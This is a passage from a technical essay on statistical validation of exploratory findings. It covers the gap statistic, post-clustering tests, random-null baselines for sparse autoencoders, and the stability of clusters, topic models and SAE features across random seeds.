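2. Generate B artificial datasets of the same size, with points spread uniformly over the range of the real data, and cluster each of them in the same way.
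3. For each k, compute the gap between the average artificial result and the real one.
4. Choose the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the next one, less an allowance for simulation error.

In symbols,

$$
\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W^{*}_{kb}-\log W_k,
\qquad
\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}
$$

Here $W^{*}_{kb}$ is the dispersion of artificial dataset $b$, and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of $\log W^{*}_{kb}$ across the artificial datasets, multiplied by $\sqrt{1+1/B}$.

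For an invented example, take a large number of points, half of them spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half between 9 and 10. The artificial points are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Ignoring sampling error, the dispersion per point is:

| k | Real data | Artificial data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.33 | 8.33 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 2.08 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.93 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.52 | 3.22 |

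The gap rises from one group to two and then falls, so the rule selects two groups. Four groups do equally well because they split each real group in half, which is one reason to choose the smallest number of groups that qualifies.

The gap statistic can show that data form a single cluster, but the silhouette can't, because it needs a second cluster for comparison. In an example in R's manual, the gap statistic is run on 256 points from a single normal distribution in three dimensions, and the best number of clusters is one (R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*).

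The result depends on the shape of the artificial data. The R function can spread its points over a box along the original axes or over a box rotated to fit the data's main directions of variation. Suppose the real points lie evenly along a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (10, 10). A box along the original axes is then a full square. Cutting the line in two reduces its dispersion to 25%, while cutting the square in two reduces it only to 62.5%. The gap therefore rises from 0 for one group to 0.92 for two, and the method reports at least two groups in an unbroken line because the square lacks the line's correlation between the axes. With the rotated box, the artificial data form the same line and the gap stays at zero.

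By default, the R function differs from what Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in two ways. It sums plain distances instead of squared ones, a difference noticed only in 2016, and it uses a different stopping rule.

The gap statistic can also fail. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, simulated two round groups whose centres were five standard deviations apart. With 1,530 points in total, the gap statistic found both groups only when the larger had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. In another test with 100 dimensions, the gap kept rising with the number of clusters, k, so the rule never selected a value of k. Both failures are relevant to judging a dictionary, because language-model activations have thousands of dimensions and features differ greatly in how often they are active.

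### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Researchers who find groups in data often test whether two of them really differ, but an ordinary significance test is misleading when the same data were used to form the groups. Suppose you draw 100 numbers from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and split them at the median. The averages of the two halves will be about −0.8 and 0.8. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1/50+1/50}=0.2$, so the halves differ by eight standard errors. If the groups had been fixed beforehand, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred trillion trials. Here a large difference was certain, because the split put the low numbers in one group and the high numbers in the other.

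*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that clustering forces the groups apart, and a test for differences between them then detects that separation. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* with 2,000 artificial datasets, each with 100 points from one normal distribution in two dimensions. They made three clusters in each dataset and compared a random pair with the standard test, which gave far too many tiny p-values. Biologists have the same problem when they cluster single cells by gene activity to identify cell types and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Gao and colleagues point out that a function in Seurat, a popular software package for such data, does this.

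Splitting the data does not solve this problem. If you cluster one half and then assign the points in the other half to those clusters, you still sort points by their position before comparing their positions. In the example above, a cut at zero learned from the first 100 numbers would divide the next 100 into halves that also differ by 1.6.

Gao and colleagues instead change the question that the p-value answers. They ask how often a difference this large would occur among datasets that produce these same two clusters:

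$$
p=P\big(\phi\ge d\ \big|\ \phi\in S\big),\qquad
\phi\sim\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n_1}+\tfrac{1}{n_2}}\;\chi_q
$$

Here $d$ is the observed distance between the cluster centres, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the cluster sizes, $q$ is the number of dimensions, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The variable $\phi$ is the distance that noise alone would produce between two groups of those sizes, and $\chi_q$ is the distribution of the length of a vector of $q$ standard normal numbers. To find the set $S$, they move the two clusters towards or away from each other and record the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. In one of their simulations, the observed distance was 4 and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances of at least 2.8.

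If k-means had split the 100 numbers, moving the halves even slightly closer together would change the boundary. Nearly every distance in $S$ would then be at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value would be unremarkable, as it should be.

The correction assumes independent, normally distributed noise of equal size in every dimension. It also needs extra conditions to make the calculation feasible, and these reduce its power to detect real differences. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) recovers much of that power by adding randomness to the clustering itself. Chen and Witten had extended the original correction to k-means in 2023.

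Even a valid small p-value doesn't establish that the data contain separate groups, because the corrected test checks whether the true averages of two clusters differ. In the earlier example of customers whose spending rises smoothly, the lower and upper halves have different true averages, so a correct test should detect a difference even though there are no separate groups. The gap statistic is closer to a test of whether groups exist.

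### Depression subtypes, gene signatures and stories

In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale and colleagues (2017) used brain scans from 1,188 people to divide depression into four subtypes. They looked for combinations of brain connections that correlated with combinations of symptoms, then clustered patients by their scores on those combinations. Classifiers built on the subtypes had a sensitivity and specificity of 82–93%, and the subtypes predicted which of 154 patients would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

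*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga et al., 2019) followed the same procedure with 187 patients who had depression or anxiety. It too found extremely high correlations between connections and symptoms, and a clear best number of clusters (three). But when it added the missing tests against chance, neither the correlations nor the clusters were statistically significant. With thousands of connections per scan and only a couple of hundred patients, some combination of connections will correlate strongly with symptoms even if the two are unrelated.

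The procedure produces high correlations and a best number of clusters even when there are no subtypes, so these results don't by themselves support the four subtypes. The subtypes could still be real, because Dinga and colleagues studied a different and more mixed group of patients and did not test the original study's treatment result, which is separate evidence for them.

Breast cancer research had a similar problem with a different null. Researchers often argued that a biological mechanism mattered in the disease because the activity of a set of genes linked to it, called a signature, predicted how long patients survived. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) found that signatures with no connection to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal, predicted survival too. It then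 compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the published signatures were not significantly better predictors than random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors.

These associations came from cell division. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and the activity of more than half of all genes in breast tumours rises or falls with the rate of growth, so almost any large set of genes carries some information about that rate. When Venet and colleagues adjusted for a marker of growth, nearly all the associations disappeared, for published and random signatures alike. The published signatures did predict outcomes, but they had been compared with no prediction at all when they should have been compared with predictions from other sets of genes.

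A plausible explanation for a result doesn't show that the result is real. In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) studied scans that search whole genomes for regions shaped by natural selection. They simulated evolution without selection, so every region a scan flagged was a false positive. They then looked up the flagged genes in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, as researchers do to check whether a list of candidates makes biological sense. They could still build a sensible biological story from the false positives. Autointerpretation similarly asks a language model to find a sensible explanation for the examples that activate a sparse autoencoder feature.

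### Dictionaries trained on random models

A language model that has not been trained has learned nothing about language. If SAE features from such a model score as well as features from a trained one, the scores can't be measuring what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each. (A token's embedding is the vector that represents it when it enters the model.)

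| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | As trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | The same | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The model's actual starting weights | The model's actual starting embeddings |
| Noise control | As trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

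They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, describe them and take the fuzzing test. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The randomised versions were also broadly closer to the trained model than to the control on explained variance and other reconstruction measures. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored clearly lower than the trained one. Anthropic researchers had also found earlier that autointerpretation scores separated trained from random single-layer models. The scores therefore don't always fail to separate the two, but among the Pythia models they did worse on the larger ones, which are more like the models people want to interpret.

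Heap and colleagues suggest that SAEs may find structure in random networks because the text itself is structured. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x=Dz$ with mostly zero entries in $z$, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$. The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, and an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their outputs sparser than their inputs, and leave open which effect matters more.

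Features score well in the version that is re-randomised throughout, where the embeddings are meaningless but each token keeps its own vector. Scores fall to chance in the noise control, where the weights are fully trained but tokens have no consistent vectors. Much of the score in the random models probably comes from features that recognise particular tokens, which are easy to describe and check. The amino-acid features that Jedryszek and Crook found in a protein model with shuffled weights are consistent with this explanation.

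To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$
H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t
$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A feature active on one token has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Entropy therefore separated trained from random models where the autointerpretation score did not. But it can't replace that score, because the noise control also had high entropy, from features that respond to no consistent pattern. The two measures together support a feature only if it is both describable and spread over many tokens.

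In the web post that launched *SAEBench* (2024, updated March 2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a random version of the model. SAEs from the trained model generally scored significantly higher on every measure except targeted probe perturbation. Heap and colleagues mostly measured different things, so the two results need not conflict. Many of the SAEBench tasks use labels such as the sentiment of a review. A random model's activations contain less usable information about sentiment, so any dictionary trained on them, good or bad, would do worse.

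A higher score for the trained model therefore reflects the model as well as the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues warn about this, since they designed most of their measures to compare SAEs on the same model. Targeted probe perturbation, the exception, illustrates the problem. It measures how much a classifier's accuracy drops when features are switched off, and classifiers on the random model have much less accuracy to lose.

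### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues, whose planted features were the subject of the last section, avoid this difficulty by leaving the model alone and randomising the SAE. They train each SAE normally but hold one part of it at, or near, its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay random. The encoder, which decides when each feature is active, learns as usual.
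- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures come from different baselines. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder, the editing score to the soft-frozen one, and for interpretability the text credits the soft-frozen decoder with 0.88. The full results for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs, show that no single baseline keeps up everywhere:

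| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing result casts the most doubt on a metric. Guessing scores 0.5, so the trained SAE is 0.22 above chance and the frozen encoder, whose features respond to random directions, is 0.14 above. Random detectors get more than 60% of the trained SAE's above-chance score, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to chance matches in a large dictionary.

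The editing scores need more care, because even a failed baseline can score near 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and its probes scored exactly 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. This is probably because half of the RAVEL score rewards leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about half marks. The trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and all the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. Ties in these cases are weak evidence about random directions, because the trained SAEs hardly managed to edit anything either. At layer 12, where editing worked, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is much closer to the score for doing nothing than to the trained score. Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained score.

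The soft-frozen decoder is also not very random. A similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves a component of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ that training can point anywhere, so each direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever target is useful. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09 with a given target. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but a similarity of 0.6 still reflects a great deal of learning. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a free component of 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. That makes the editing test look undemanding, but it doesn't show that random directions pass it.

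They chose the limit of 0.8 partly because ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting directions early in training. After a tenth of its training, one SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and its directions still had similarities of around 0.8 with their starting points. They suggest that SAEs get most of their performance from tiny adjustments to random directions. By the calculation above, an adjustment of that size isn't tiny, so the soft-frozen decoder may be better understood as an SAE that stopped learning early than as a random baseline.

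The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for interpretability, because a description explains when a feature is active and the encoder determines that. If only the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, the encoder can still learn sensible detectors, so a high interpretability score is not very surprising. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The metric did distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one here, although 30% is still a lot of interpretable features for random detectors.

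Trained SAEs also did better in the significance tests than the word "match" suggests. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, they were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three runs on each side, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well.

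Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Their evidence supports this modest reading. If a random dictionary gets most of a trained dictionary's score on a benchmark, a high score there doesn't show that the trained dictionary is good. A tie between the two also doesn't show that the trained dictionary missed the true features, as with TopK in the last section.

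### Choosing what to randomise

A good null removes the structure that the claim is about and keeps everything else. A null that removes too much is easy to beat. Heap and colleagues' noise control, for example, removes the identity of every token, and even SAEs on random models pass that test easily. A real finding can look like an artefact if the null removes too little or lets the procedure learn the structure back, as can happen with the soft-frozen decoder.

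The right choice therefore follows from the claim, and one dictionary may need several nulls:

| Claim about a dictionary | Null baseline | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The features reflect what the model learned in training | The same SAE design, trained on the model with re-randomised weights and its original embeddings | Tokens and the model's architecture are enough to earn the score |
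| SAE training found good detectors | Frozen encoder | Random detectors are enough |
| The features' directions matter for editing | Frozen decoder | Almost any directions will do, if the encoder can adapt to them |
| This particular feature matters for the outcome | Randomly chosen features from the same dictionary that are active equally often | The outcome responds to most features, as survival did to most genes |

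The last row applies Venet and colleagues' comparison to a single feature. Matching features on how often they are active is important because a feature that is active on half of all tokens will affect more outputs than a rare one. Genetic screens include a similar comparison in the experiment by using guides that target no gene.

A random baseline should keep everything not under test the same, including dictionary size, the number of active features and the scale of the values. Heap and colleagues' re-randomised models, which keep the mean and variance of the trained weights, gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did. Someone who used only the starting weights as a baseline could have attributed to training a difference that partly came from the size of the weights.

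The null also has to go through the whole procedure, including any choices made along the way. Dinga and colleagues found correlations that looked impressive until they accounted for the search that had produced them. The same rule prevents a baseline from having an unfair advantage over the tool. Korznikov and colleagues tried two ways of setting the random starting values and used the better one for each baseline in their main comparison, then quoted a different baseline for each metric. The best of several attempts tends to score higher by luck alone, so the trained SAE should get as many attempts, or each baseline should be compared with it separately. Korznikov and colleagues do recommend reading the gap on each metric separately, over several runs. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so adding all three baselines to a new design takes a moderate amount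 of computing, about a day and a half per run.

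## Whether the same findings appear on a second run

K-means starts from random centres, and an SAE starts from random weights. A rerun with another random seed may therefore give a different answer, as may a rerun on another sample of the data. Stability is how closely the answers agree. Measuring it requires no labels or human judges, which makes it attractive for exploratory tools, but runs can agree for reasons unrelated to whether their answers are correct.

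### Clustering the data again and again

People who cluster data mostly use stability to choose the number of groups. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the general procedure:

1. For each candidate number of groups k, make several altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise.
2. Cluster every copy into k groups.
3. Compare every pair of clusterings on the points they have in common.
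4. Average the disagreement for each k, and choose the k with the least.

The third step needs some care because group labels are arbitrary. One run's "group 1" may be another run's "group 2", so the comparison first renames the groups to fit as well as possible:

$$
d(C,C')=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{C(x_i)\neq\pi(C'(x_i))\}
$$

Here $C(x_i)$ is the group of point $i$ in one clustering, and $\pi$ is a renaming of the groups in the other. In the earlier example with six points, the clusterings {1,2,3},{4,5,6} and {1,2},{3,4,5,6} differ only in where point 3 is placed, so their distance is 1/6.

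The copies must differ from the original enough that the clusters can change, but not so much that they destroy the structure. Disagreement also grows with the number of clusters, k, even when the data have no groups, so many researchers divide it by the disagreement on data without groups. Von Luxburg reports that in her experience dividing often made no difference, and that nobody had compared the variants thoroughly.

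Four equal clumps of points at the corners of a square show why stability might reveal the right k. With k = 2, a left–right split and a top–bottom split are equally good, so the answer changes from sample to sample. With k = 5, the algorithm has to cut one clump in two, and which one depends on the sample. Only k = 4 gives the same answer every time.

### A wrong answer that repeats

Four clumps at the corners of a square make stability look like a better test of the number of clusters than it is. Because the square is symmetric, k-means with k = 2 can split it in two equally good ways, so its answer can change between runs. If you stretch the square into a rectangle, k-means always separates the two distant ends. The answer is then stable, although there are still four clumps.

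*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proves a general version of this. Suppose an algorithm always finds the grouping with the best score on its sample. If one grouping is best for the whole population, the algorithm will land near it in large samples, because sample scores will be close to population scores. The algorithm is then stable whether or not k, the number of clusters, is right. If symmetry makes several groupings equally good, it is unstable.

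Their example has points spread evenly over two stretches of a line, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With k = 3, k-means has two equally good solutions, with centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14. Different samples give different solutions, so k = 3 is unstable, as it should be. But if the right-hand stretch contains slightly more of the points, the first solution is always better, and k = 3 becomes stable even though the data still have two groups.

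Clustering can also be unstable even with the right number of clusters. In an invented example, a dense dot of points is surrounded by a ring. Most people would see two groups, but k-means with k = 2 can only divide the points with a straight line. Because the picture looks the same from every angle, the direction of that line changes from sample to sample.

Clustering points spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives stable results for any number of clusters, because the single best way to divide the interval is into equal pieces. The company that split its smoothly varying customers in two would therefore find nearly the same boundary in every large sample, and might mistake this for proof that the groups are real.

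Von Luxburg later concluded that the warning is largely an artefact of assuming that k-means always finds the best grouping. In practice, k-means often stops at a good but not optimal grouping, which depends on where its centres start. Suppose the data have two well-separated clumps, k is 3, and each clump receives at least one starting centre. The centres then stay in their clumps, and the extra one splits the left clump in about half the runs and the right clump in the others. A k that is too large can therefore be unstable even without symmetry in the data. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, use this to explain why choosing the most stable k often gives the true number of clusters when they are well separated. The argument requires a suitable way of placing the starting centres, and it gives no definite result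 for a k that is too small.

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that when groupings of different samples disagree a lot, many points lie close to the boundaries between groups. But a boundary can also run through a dense region of points and still be stable. Instability is therefore decent evidence against a grouping, while stability is much weaker evidence for one.

### Topics that change between runs

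Many people use topic models for content analysis, in which researchers read texts, propose categories and assign the texts to them. A human coder who sorted the same texts differently a month later would lose credibility. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) applied the same standard of stability to topic models in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*. They compared LDA, fitted with the MALLET software package, with four neural models on two collections of English texts.

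They kept the number of topics fixed and varied the other settings, since practitioners have no reliable defaults for them. To compare two runs, they measured how much each topic in one run overlapped with each topic in the other, giving most weight to the words at the top of each topic's list. They then matched the topics one to one, minimizing the total distance between matched topics.

LDA was significantly more stable than the neural models. In one of its runs on Wikipedia, the top words of a weather topic began with "storm tropical hurricane winds depression". Even in the least similar of the nine other runs, the matching topic had nine of the same ten top words. The Dirichlet-VAE, the neural model that had scored highest on NPMI in Hoyle and colleagues' earlier study, also had a topic about tropical storms. In its least similar run, the closest match contained "southwestward", "intensifying"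 and "conventionally".

Among 35 papers that had proposed neural topic models since 2019, Hoyle and colleagues found none that compared models on stability. They also found a simple remedy: combining the topics from several runs reliably did better than the individual runs. They call stability necessary but not sufficient for a good content analysis. For example, a program that returned the same list of topics for every collection would be perfectly stable.

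### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Two SAEs that start from different random weights also store their features in different orders, so researchers have to match the features before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did it as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature direction in one SAE and every feature direction in the other.
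2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Do the same with the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active.
4. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

The threshold is far above what chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given target would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. The measured similarities also formed two peaks, one high and one low, so putting the threshold between them was reasonable.

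Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed, but the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

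Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. The Hungarian algorithm paired it with a feature for characters inside longer words, with a similarity of only 0.10. But features shared by more seeds had better descriptions on average.

The share of features that reappear in a second run depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, it fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that use the older L1 penalty shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90%.

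Runs can also look more alike because they started from the same random seed, and researchers may not know that they did. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind, which had trained those SAEs, that they all started from the same seed, so the matches may partly reflect shared starting weights. In the extreme case of the frozen decoder from the last section, two runs with the same seed would have identical directions without having learned any of them.

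### No match, but the same space

A failed match can mean that a feature was noise, but it can also mean that two SAEs described the same thing in different terms. Suppose one SAE has four features whose directions are the coordinate axes $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$, and another has these instead (an invented example):

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1&=\tfrac12(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4), & f_2&=\tfrac12(e_1+e_2-e_3-e_4),\\
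f_3&=\tfrac12(e_1-e_2+e_3-e_4), & f_4&=\tfrac12(e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The new directions are also perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Each has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one, so the best pairing reaches 0.5 throughout and no feature passes the threshold of 0.7. The two dictionaries share 0% of their features. But both sets span the same four-dimensional space. For example, $e_1=\tfrac12(f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4)$, and similar sums, some with minus signs, give the other axes. (An SAE's activations can't be negative, so a real one would need the reversed directions as well.)

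Sparsity normally determines which set is better. If the activations mostly lie along one axis at a time, the old dictionary needs one active feature where the new one needs four. The choice is ambiguous only if the data don't clearly favour either set, and then it can depend on the random seed.

To look for this ambiguity, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the seed. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's much lower 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

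Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and about 10% were unstable. To see how much each kind mattered, they switched off a random set of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's ability to predict the next token, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

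Descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to contain the word "substring" (39%, against 11% for stable features) and less likely to contain "phrase" (4%, against 32%). Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, capital letters and punctuation. This makes their loss less worrying, although the tests average over ordinary text and could understate the importance of a feature that matters only in rare contexts.

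As a group, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. A subspace fitted to the unstable features of one SAE also captured the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as its own, so they were not random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether a shared subspace could produce such instability. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

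This makes the explanation plausible, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the explanation covers every unstable feature. The real subspace is also much less tidy than a plane. It effectively spans about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The seeds agree more closely than chance would explain, but it would be misleading to picture a few small, well-defined regions that each SAE divides up differently.

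Stability did separate real structure from artefacts in one important case. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. Machine-written descriptions of the features could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia.

### More data or another training method

If the random seed affects results because the data don't fully determine them, training on more data might make the results more consistent between runs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

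*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and several benchmark scores came close to the reference with much less data, but the features did not. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

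| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

The gap between the columns shows why a threshold is necessary. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small SAE's feature responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while the feature paired with it responded to mathematical expressions and code.

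These percentages are hard to interpret because two full-size runs with different seeds might not match perfectly either, so the 29% should not be compared with 100%. The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would almost never happen with independent starts. If so, some of the agreement in the "same partner" columns comes from the common start, and independent runs could agree less. Their practical advice still seems right. A small training set may be enough for reconstruction, but people who study individual features should check whether those features reappear in another run.

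In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) change the training method. They suspect that the encoder is the problem, because it estimates the feature activations in a single step and the dictionary then learns from any poor estimates. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder. For each input, it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the activations that minimise the usual loss. It then refits the sizes of the chosen activations without the sparsity penalty, which would shrink them, and updates the dictionary. An extra penalty discourages near-duplicate features from being active together.

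On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. On four vision and language models, matched features in different runs had an average cosine of 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9% higher than the strongest. Agreement about when features were active improved more, by 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the strongest. ConSDL's search makes training require more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small models.

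The partial versions of the method also show that a worse dictionary can get a higher stability score. On an image model, a version without the duplicate penalty had an average cosine of 0.85, against 0.78 for the full method. But 5,564 of its 12,288 features were duplicates, while the full method had one duplicate.

Discarding features can have a similar effect. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model. Among the features still in use, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, which is a real improvement but proportionally much smaller than the rise in the shared fraction. Jedryszek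 and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE from the start might have had much the same effect.

### When a second run matters

How much stability matters depends on what people claim about a feature. If they claim it is one of the units in which the model computes, it should reappear when the SAE is trained with another seed, since the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are better viewed as a useful way of dividing up the activations than as a complete list of what the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues' results weaken this conclusion for the stable half of a dictionary, but a feature can be stable merely because every SAE is trained to favor sparse descriptions.

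Claims that something is absent depend even more on stability. If a safety researcher finds no feature related to deception in a dictionary, but another seed would have produced one, the researcher has learned very little about the model. Pooling features from several seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did to build more stable dictionaries, makes the search more thorough, but the nine-seed result suggests that a nearly full list would take many runs.

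For someone who only wants ideas to test, an unstable feature can be as good as a stable one. The feature for Supreme Court citations appeared in one run and had no close match in another, but anyone can write citations and check whether it detects them. If the feature leads to a finding about the model that survives an independent test, it doesn't matter that the feature would be missing from a run with another seed. In that case, stability mainly helps in deciding which candidates to test first and estimating how many others a single run misses.

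Findings that appear on a second run still need to be checked on different data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that separated human from machine texts because of how the texts in one dataset ended. Another SAE would probably learn a punctuation feature too, and it would be just as misleading on the same texts. A second run on the same data repeats the data's faults, which is why geneticists also check their findings in samples from other laboratories.

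## Choosing hits with controls and false discovery rates

A ranked list has a top entry even if nothing tested had an effect. Geneticists therefore build controls into a screen to help them decide how many of the top-ranked genes to follow up. People who search a feature dictionary have to make the same decision, often without such controls.

### From library to ranked list

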